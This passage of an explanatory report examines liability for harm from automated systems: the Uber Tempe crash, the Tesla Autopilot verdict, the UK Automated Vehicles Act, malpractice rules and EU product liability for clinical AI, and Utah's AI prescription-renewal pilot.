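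Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to log unusual events, but its records showed that she had not touched it just before the crash.

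### What Uber had decided beforehand

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Complacency differs from automation bias, a related problem in which a person accepts a system's wrong answer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

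The board criticised several of Uber's choices, which made the operator's attention more important and less reliable:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving.
- It suppressed braking in emergencies and did not brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid.
- In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also had to log unusual events on the tablet, and so had to look away from the road.
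- It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Occasional checks over less than a year had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.
- It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job without experience in safety management.

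The first choice may have mattered most. Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on and varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

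Uber had technical reasons for disabling the Volvo systems, since the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. It solved both problems within nine months of the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it also had two operators in each car again and a camera that alerted them if they looked away for several seconds. These safeguards were therefore feasible, although Uber had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, which makes sudden braking less risky.

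### Criminal charges

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

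Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, ABC15 reports. No court therefore ruled on whether she was guilty of homicide or how much responsibility Uber bore.

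### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, while ideas about responsibility stay the same. American aviation rules, for instance, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the autopilot flies most of the journey. After an accident, press coverage and official statements tend to focus on the person closest to it. Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes in isolation from the decisions that shaped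 them.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot stopped working and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them mistakenly pulled the nose up, which led to a stall. The two younger pilots had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft and had little practice in such conditions. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the stall became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, which returned whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this plane. American news reports nevertheless led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

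Elish sees the Tempe crash as another likely example. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against Vasquez. But the comparison with the pilots is imperfect, because they were trying to save the plane with confusing information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and was looking away, which broke a rule she had learned in training. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include the power to intervene and knowledge of the situation. Vasquez had the power to prevent the crash for several seconds. She lacked the knowledge mainly because she was not looking, and much of the blame for that is hers.

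Vasquez's failure does not necessarily reduce Uber's blame, because when either of two parties could have prevented a death, one party's failure does not excuse the other's. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching, or if Uber had left the Volvo's braking system on.

An operator who followed the rules might also have failed to stop in time. If the road ahead looked clear as the car left the curve and she looked down for three seconds to log an event on the tablet, she would have looked up 0.9 seconds before the impact, too late to stop. Uber told operators to log events only when it was safe, so she might have waited. But if a three-second glance can lead to a crash, the system depends on a level of attention that few people could keep up for a whole shift.

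The blame placed on Vasquez was therefore not mostly mistaken, but the consequences were lopsided. She was the only person prosecuted, even though others had removed the safeguards that would have made her lapse survivable. Polk may still have been right, because a weak safety culture can be hard to turn into a criminal charge. The NTSB's account is more balanced, although it too puts the operator first and lists the company among the contributing factors.

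### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. It can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. At 62 mph, a car would travel about 270 feet if its driver spent three seconds looking for a phone.

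Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden the car's automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had not warned them properly.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Of about $129 million in compensation, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, who bore the rest of the fault, had settled separately.

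The jury could blame both McGee and the manufacturer because comparative fault law divides responsibility according to how much each party contributed. McGee was careless because he took his eyes off the road. But a manufacturer can also be at fault if it should have foreseen such carelessness and could have reduced the danger with a better design or a clearer warning. Attention monitors are meant to address the risk that drivers will look away. McGee's negligence may therefore reduce the manufacturer's share of the fault without eliminating it.

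In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla does not owe McGee's 67%. Punitive damages work differently because they punish the defendant's own conduct. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes, so much of the argument since the trial has been about them.

Later that month Tesla asked the trial judge to discard the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports. Tesla complained, among other things, that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, according to Electrek (2026), a news and commentary site. Electrek also reports that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement. Judge Beth Bloom refused to discard the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

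Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber led a coalition that filed a brief for Tesla on 9 July, arguing that courts should not make carmakers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This argument has some merit, because a jury sees one crash and may not consider what a feature would cost or what new problems it might cause. But industry practice can lag behind a known risk. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

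The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, also filed a brief that day, contending that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total from $243 million to about $170 million, without changing the division of fault.

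### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In the American cases, prosecutors and a jury had to decide who was responsible after someone died. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the question in advance for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself.

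Some of these cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, the user generally cannot be guilty of offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Instead, the entity answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation. The entity also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds required information. The user keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates injured people first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

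If the car needs the user to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which begins a handover period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself safely in the meantime, and if she does not respond, it must handle that safely too, for instance by coming to a stop. The Act does not set the period's length in seconds. If regulators required ten, a car at 70 mph would travel about 1,030 feet (310 metres) before the user had to take over, compared with the 12 feet left after Uber's alert.

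The user's immunity ends with the handover period, so someone who slept through the demand to take over could be prosecuted for what the car did next. This rule is much fairer than expecting a person to notice an emergency without help, but the user could still become a moral crumple zone if the period were too short for her to understand the traffic around her. According to Elish, Google's self-driving project moved away from designs in which the car hands difficult situations to a person, because it could not reasonably make the handover work.

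The Act would not have shifted responsibility in either American case. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or the road so they can intervene immediately. Vasquez and McGee both had to monitor theirs, so British law would have treated each of them as the driver. The Act is more relevant to how companies sell cars like McGee's, because it restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. The NTSB had warned that names such as Autopilot add to public confusion.

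The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but its main parts are not yet in force. The government aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of passenger services without a safety driver starting in spring 2026. Before the main scheme can start, ministers must make detailed regulations, including requirements that will determine how much time a user gets to take over.

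## Clinical malpractice: who is liable when an AI output is followed or rejected

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Few countries have done the same for medical AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, in which only four countries reported having liability standards for errors by AI systems. Elsewhere, a patient who sues over a missed diagnosis must rely on general rules about careless professionals, their employers and defective products. Under these rules, a doctor may have to defend either accepting or rejecting an AI output.

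### One missed bleed, three possible defendants

Suppose a man hits his head and goes to a hospital that uses a tool for finding bleeding in head scans. The radiologist reports no bleed, and the emergency department sends him home. He collapses the next day and survives with permanent brain damage. Another radiologist later sees a small bleed on the scan. The man could sue the first radiologist, the hospital and the developer, but he would have to prove something different against each.

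To succeed in a negligence claim against the radiologist, he must show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, and that this caused his injury. The duty is rarely in dispute. Whether she met the standard is harder to decide, because competent radiologists also miss faint bleeds, so each side will normally call experts to say whether a careful colleague would have seen this one. The tool's output is relevant to that question because it is part of what she knew when she wrote her report.

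Causation can defeat the claim even if her mistake was obvious. Courts traditionally require the patient to show that the mistake probably caused the injury. Let b be the chance of a bad outcome with late treatment and a the chance with prompt treatment. If delay never helps anyone, the share of bad outcomes after late treatment that are due to the delay is

(b − a) / b

With b at 60% and a at 25%, the share is 58%, and the man can win. If a is 35%, the share falls to 42%, and under the traditional rule he gets nothing, although the delay made his prospects much worse. (Some American states let patients claim for the lost chance itself.)

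The hospital can be liable in two ways. One is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In England, NHS trusts employ most hospital doctors, so vicarious liability is usually straightforward to establish. Many American radiologists work for separate groups under contract, so the hospital may be able to argue that a radiologist was not its employee.

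The hospital itself can also be negligent. It may have set the tool's threshold too high, left one radiologist to read every scan that night, or never tested the tool on its own patients. The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI is voluntary, but the man's lawyer could use it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. These failures are hard to discover because the patient's notes don't record things like a change to the threshold a month earlier.

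The man's claim against the developer would probably rest on product liability. In much of American law, he would have to show that the tool was defectively designed or made, or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. He may not have to prove that anyone was careless, although design and warning claims often come close to requiring it. Developers have two defences that makers of ordinary goods lack. They can argue that software is not a product, a point on which American courts have disagreed, and that their duty to warn was to the doctor, as an informed intermediary, and not to the patient.

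Claims are even harder for patients in England. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that courts have held that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act would probably cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge, but it would not cover a standalone diagnostic program. A patient suing over such a program would have to prove that the developer was negligent, which may mean reconstructing how the developer trained and tested the model. The Law Commission plans to review this area.

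The radiologist therefore tends to be the easiest defendant to sue. Vicarious liability may spare her from paying, but it doesn't clear her of fault. In the United States, anyone who pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report it to a national database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise.

### When the doctor is exposed

A doctor's liability depends much more on whether she gave standard care than on whether the AI was right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, *JAMA*, 2019) works through the combinations. The table applies its scheme to an invented example in which a tool recommends a drug dose and the standard dose is 10 mg. The tool is right if its dose is the better one for this patient.

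| AI recommends | Right or wrong | Doctor's response | Dose given | Harm to the patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (standard) | Right | Follows | 10 mg | No | No |
| 10 mg (standard) | Right | Rejects | 20 mg | Yes | Probably |
| 10 mg (standard) | Wrong | Follows | 10 mg | Yes | Probably not |
| 10 mg (standard) | Wrong | Rejects | 20 mg | No | No |
| 20 mg (unusual) | Right | Follows | 20 mg | No | No |
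| 20 mg (unusual) | Right | Rejects | 10 mg | Yes | Probably not |
| 20 mg (unusual) | Wrong | Follows | 20 mg | Yes | Probably |
| 20 mg (unusual) | Wrong | Rejects | 10 mg | No | No |

Four of the combinations harm the patient. The doctor could be liable in the two where she gave 20 mg, once because she rejected good advice and once because she followed bad advice. If she always gives 10 mg, she is fairly safe from liability whatever the tool recommends. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. Used that way, AI loses much of its value because it can't improve on standard care.

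In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley reports advice that doctors should learn when to apply an available algorithm and how much to trust it.

The "probably not" answers are the most likely to change, because the standard of care is not fixed. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios, but the court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine than in other industries. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a restatement of malpractice law that gives custom less weight.

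If using a well-tested dosing tool became part of competent practice, a doctor who rejected a correct recommendation of 20 mg could no longer rely on the fact that 10 mg used to be standard. Physicians Practice (2026) discusses how declining to use AI could create liability, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) expects that the standard of care may come to include AI. Neither cites a court that has ruled this way, and most tools have far too little evidence behind them to justify such a ruling. The Epic Sepsis Model's performance varied widely between hospitals, so a court should also ask whether the tool worked well where the doctor was using it.

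According to Phillips, Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, fears that doctors will face claims if they reject an output that turns out to have been appropriate, and will become a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages, if they follow a bad one. The term is close in meaning to Elish's "moral crumple zone". Medical Protection has an interest in limiting claims against its members, and the risk under current rules is smaller than it suggests, because a doctor who gave standard care usually has a good defence in both situations. The risk would grow if experts began to disagree about whether standard care includes the tool.

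### What mock jurors decide

The table is less useful for the missed bleed, because everyone agrees that a radiologist should report a bleed she can see. The dispute is over whether she should have seen this one, and the tool's output becomes evidence on that point.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how much this evidence matters in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For each condition, the researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same but varied what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

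| What the AI had found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found what the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when she rejected a correct AI output than when she worked without AI. She gained little protection when the AI made the same mistake she did, and the small differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to work without AI.

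These judgements are understandable but hard on anyone whose tool raises many false alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will raise 450 correct flags and 950 false ones. A radiologist who rejects every false flag and 5% of the correct ones will reject about 970 flags and be right about 98% of the time. But a jury will hear about one of the 22 or so correct flags she rejected, and will see that the software had marked the exact spot.

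Participants in the experiment were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, especially in the brain bleed case. A hospital that measures its tool's false alarm rate therefore gives its radiologists evidence they can use in court as well as in the clinic. Without that information, fear of a lawsuit will probably lead radiologists to accept more of its flags, both right and wrong. More patients would then have unnecessary scans and treatment, for which they are less likely to sue.

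*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) found a different pattern for treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage over those who accepted it.

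The first result agrees with the liability table, but the second does not, because in the table a doctor who follows standard care is safer. Jurors seem to treat the AI's advice as some evidence of what is reasonable, even when it departs from usual practice. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment, and may encourage it. Their conclusion is more optimistic than that of Price, Gerke and Cohen, and it probably depends on the AI seeming credible. Jurors might think differently after hearing an expert criticize the tool's testing in detail.

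These experiments are good evidence that the AI's output changes people's judgements, because participants were randomly assigned to the version they read. They are much weaker evidence about how often doctors will lose in court. Participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end in settlement or dismissal before any jury votes.

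Deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. If 12 jurors each independently had a 50% chance of favouring the patient, a majority would favour him in the first vote about 39% of the time. If each had a 73% chance, this would rise to 92%. The side that leads in the first vote usually wins, so a 23-point difference between individual jurors could become a larger difference between verdicts. But one juror who understands false alarms might persuade the others. Lawyers negotiating a settlement will guess how a jury would decide, so the experiments may influence what patients receive even if no jury hears the case.

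### How contracts move the loss

A court's division of blame may not determine who finally pays, because the contract between the hospital and the developer often contains an indemnification clause, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses from legal claims.

Suppose a jury awards the man with the missed bleed $2 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the radiologist, 50% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. The hospital employs the radiologist, so it pays $1.4 million and the developer pays $600,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would pay the full $2 million and probably the developer's legal costs. The patient would receive the same amount, provided the hospital could pay, but the developer would have much less financial reason to fix the tool.

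A contract can also require the developer to cover claims that its product causes. This indemnity may be worth less than it looks, because software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for example at a year's fees. If the hospital pays $150,000 a year for the tool, an indemnity with that cap would cover a quarter of the developer's own $600,000 share. The indemnity also depends on the developer having the money to pay. Bauer points to insurance exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, which can leave a provider with only its own capital to back the indemnity.

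Doctors are badly placed to negotiate the terms of AI vendors' contracts. An employed radiologist never sees the contract, and a doctor in private practice may accept it with a click. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece about psychiatric software, criticises vendors whose terms leave clinicians with all the risk from the model's mistakes. It calls this approach "Assume nothing, disclaim everything" and argues that it was tolerable when software scheduled appointments but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification from vendors.

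Developers have reasons to refuse broad indemnities. They sell the same tool to many hospitals, cannot monitor how each one sets its threshold or staffs its night shift, and could face claims from all of them at once if an update went wrong. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says vendors are likely to resist such indemnities, especially where they use a hospital's data to improve models for other customers. Using the data is a less persuasive reason to refuse, since the developer profits from it. A fairer clause would make each side cover the faults it controls, so the developer would pay for a bad update and the hospital for a threshold outside the recommended range.

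Colorado's new act voids contract clauses that shift liability for discrimination, but it doesn't void clauses that shift liability for an ordinary missed diagnosis. Who bears that liability still depends mostly on bargaining power, and a small hospital has little when it buys from a large software company.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the association's view, nobody should expect doctors to be the last defence against a tool's errors when others make many of the decisions about building and deploying it. The AMA also uses the framework to criticise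 vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) summarises the main principle, that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. This is close to an older idea in the economics of law, that the party who could have avoided the accident most cheaply should be liable. Suppose a hospital raised the tool's threshold for flagging scans last month and never checked the result, and the tool then missed a bleed. The hospital could have prevented the miss by reviewing a few dozen scans. The radiologist could have caught the bleed only by reading every scan as though the tool did not exist, which would defeat the purpose of buying it.

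Under this principle, the doctor will sometimes be responsible. If the bleed was large and the tool had flagged it, she was the last person able to prevent the harm and needed only to look. The principle is also hard to apply after an injury, because the patient doesn't know whether the fault was in the training data, the threshold or the reading. With three separate duties, the patient may face three defendants who each blame the other two.

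*AI liability*, the Becker's Hospital Review article, proposes a similar but more detailed split. Developers would answer for design, data, performance claims and disclosure of known limits and updates. Health systems would answer for buying carefully, testing locally, fitting the tool into the workflow and training staff. Clinicians would answer for using the tool appropriately, checking its outputs in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they rely on or override it. The article also calls for time-stamped records of which version ran and what it displayed, which would help a patient identify the right defendant. But the duty to explain overrides may have a drawback, since Sterz and colleagues suspect that overseers who must justify disagreement will disagree less.

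The liability framework was one of several AMA moves that autumn. On 13 October the association had released a separate framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Courts and hospitals do not have to follow this framework, which, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

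On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

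The first proposal would address the problem that Bernstein and colleagues found, but its value depends on how it is drafted. In the liability table, two doctors each harm a patient after rejecting correct AI advice. The one who gave the standard dose already has a good defence. The other gave an unusual dose, and it is hard to see why an AI's advice against it should protect her. A narrower law could provide that declining AI advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, while leaving doctors liable for treatment that was careless on other grounds.

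The AMA has an interest in limiting physicians' liability for AI and has campaigned for this for years. Its *AI state advocacy policy priorities* lists liability for the use or non-use of AI tools among its three main concerns at state level. Its argument may still be right, because the people who choose and configure these systems control much of the risk. But if doctors are less liable, someone else must pay, and that could be the patient if a vendor's contract or bankruptcy blocks compensation.

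Hospitals believe they are the ones who end up paying. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and the companies building the most advanced models are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. When asked who is responsible if something goes wrong, he said that for now it is the health system. Tanner, who reports his remarks, adds that hospitals worry about agents acting outside their protected systems and exposing patients' records. The AMA's complaint and the hospitals' can both be justified, because the hospital may pay for a mistake that stays on the doctor's record.

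Some states are protecting doctors' judgement rather than deciding how to divide damages. California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). This should help a radiologist whose manager discourages overrides. It may also help the hospital's lawyers, who can argue that the radiologist made her own decision and is therefore responsible for any mistake.

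### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has done more than the United States to make claims against developers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. A patient injured in 2028 by a tool his hospital installed in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the old rules, under which it was unclear whether standalone software counted as a product.

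The new directive settles that point. Software, including AI systems, is a product whether it comes inside a scanner, as a download or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The developer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

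Developers also remain responsible after the sale. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. A developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer of the head-scan tool released a new version that missed small bleeds, it could not defend itself by proving that the original version had found them.

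Such claims have always been hard to prove because the patient has to show what went wrong inside a system that belongs to someone else. Under the directive, once the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or records of earlier complaints. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but a developer can't refuse disclosure merely because the information is confidential.

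The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply with the order, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or a causal link, he can ask the court to presume either or both, as long as he shows that whatever he asks it to presume is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

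The man whose bleed was missed might show that it was visible, the tool gave it a very low score and other hospitals had reported similar misses. He would not have to explain which part of the model had failed. The presumption for breaking safety rules could eventually cover breaches of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but those requirements don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

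None of this makes the hospital liable as a deployer. The directive applies to manufacturers and, in some cases, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that drug and device companies count as manufacturers when they embed AI in their devices or patient apps. A hospital would also count as a manufacturer if it built its own tool, or if it substantially modified another developer's tool outside that developer's control. If the hospital only bought the tool, set the threshold too high and left one radiologist to cover the night, the patient has to sue the hospital under national negligence law.

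The directive does help the patient if a defect in the tool and a mistake by the hospital both contributed to the harm. The hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes him, so he can recover the whole sum from the developer, which can then try to reclaim part of it from the hospital. The developer also can't exclude its liability to him by contract. This is more generous to the injured person than Florida's approach in the Tesla case, where each defendant generally owed only its own share of the compensation.

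In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order both deployers and developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

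The man with the missed bleed would have needed that second law most if the hospital were at fault. He can obtain the developer's test results under the Product Liability Directive, but whether he can get the hospital's threshold settings, staffing records and internal audits depends on the country where he was treated. German law helps patients somewhat by presuming an error when a risk the hospital could fully control causes the injury. A threshold looks like such a risk, though a hospital would probably argue that choosing one is a medical judgement about how many false alarms its staff can handle.

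## AI prescription renewals in Utah: who answers when the system acts more on its own

Since around the start of 2026, Utah has been testing software from Doctronic that assesses patients' requests to renew prescriptions. A physician still approves each renewal, but the plan is for the software to eventually send most renewals to pharmacies without a clinician seeing them. If one of those renewals harmed a patient, there would be no clinician who had reviewed the case, as there is when a radiologist is sued for missing a bleed on a scan.

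State law normally lets only licensed prescribers decide whether to renew a prescription. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a supervised trial, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic built the software and offers it directly to patients, so it is both developer and deployer, as Uber was in Tempe.

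### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and her prescription has run out. Doctronic described the steps she would take to renew it in a proposal included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

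Doctronic must first tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name matches hers and looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

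Otherwise it asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has new side effects, illnesses or allergies. It also checks her other medicines for interactions and asks about any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. It must hand over cases that are complex or contain conflicting information. She can ask for a human at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

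The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, from vitamin D to antidepressants and blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or by video.

### When a clinician reviews the decision

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and, every quarter, analyse the cases the software handed over.

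*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be much stricter than the agreement's wording, because the list has nine classes. Under the agreement, 250 patients who each renewed one drug would average 1.3 renewals per drug, so the first phase could end before a physician had reviewed any renewals of some drugs.

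Besides reaching the number, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in the first phase before the second begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal.

The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would end Doctronic's protection from the licensing rules. This gives someone outside the company the power to stop the whole system. But the state relies heavily on Doctronic's own monthly reports, and cancelling the agreement would not retrieve a 90-day supply that a patient already has at home.

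### Results from the first five months

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%, according to state data in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the handovers. The table shows these shares as numbers of requests.

| What the software did | What the physician thought | Per 1,000 requests |
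|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
| Handed the case over | Agreed | 193 |
| Handed the case over | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

Physicians judged that 258 cases needed more than the software's assessment, and the software identified 193 of them, or 75%. A physician catches the other 65 in the first phase, but in the second phase they would go to the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them.

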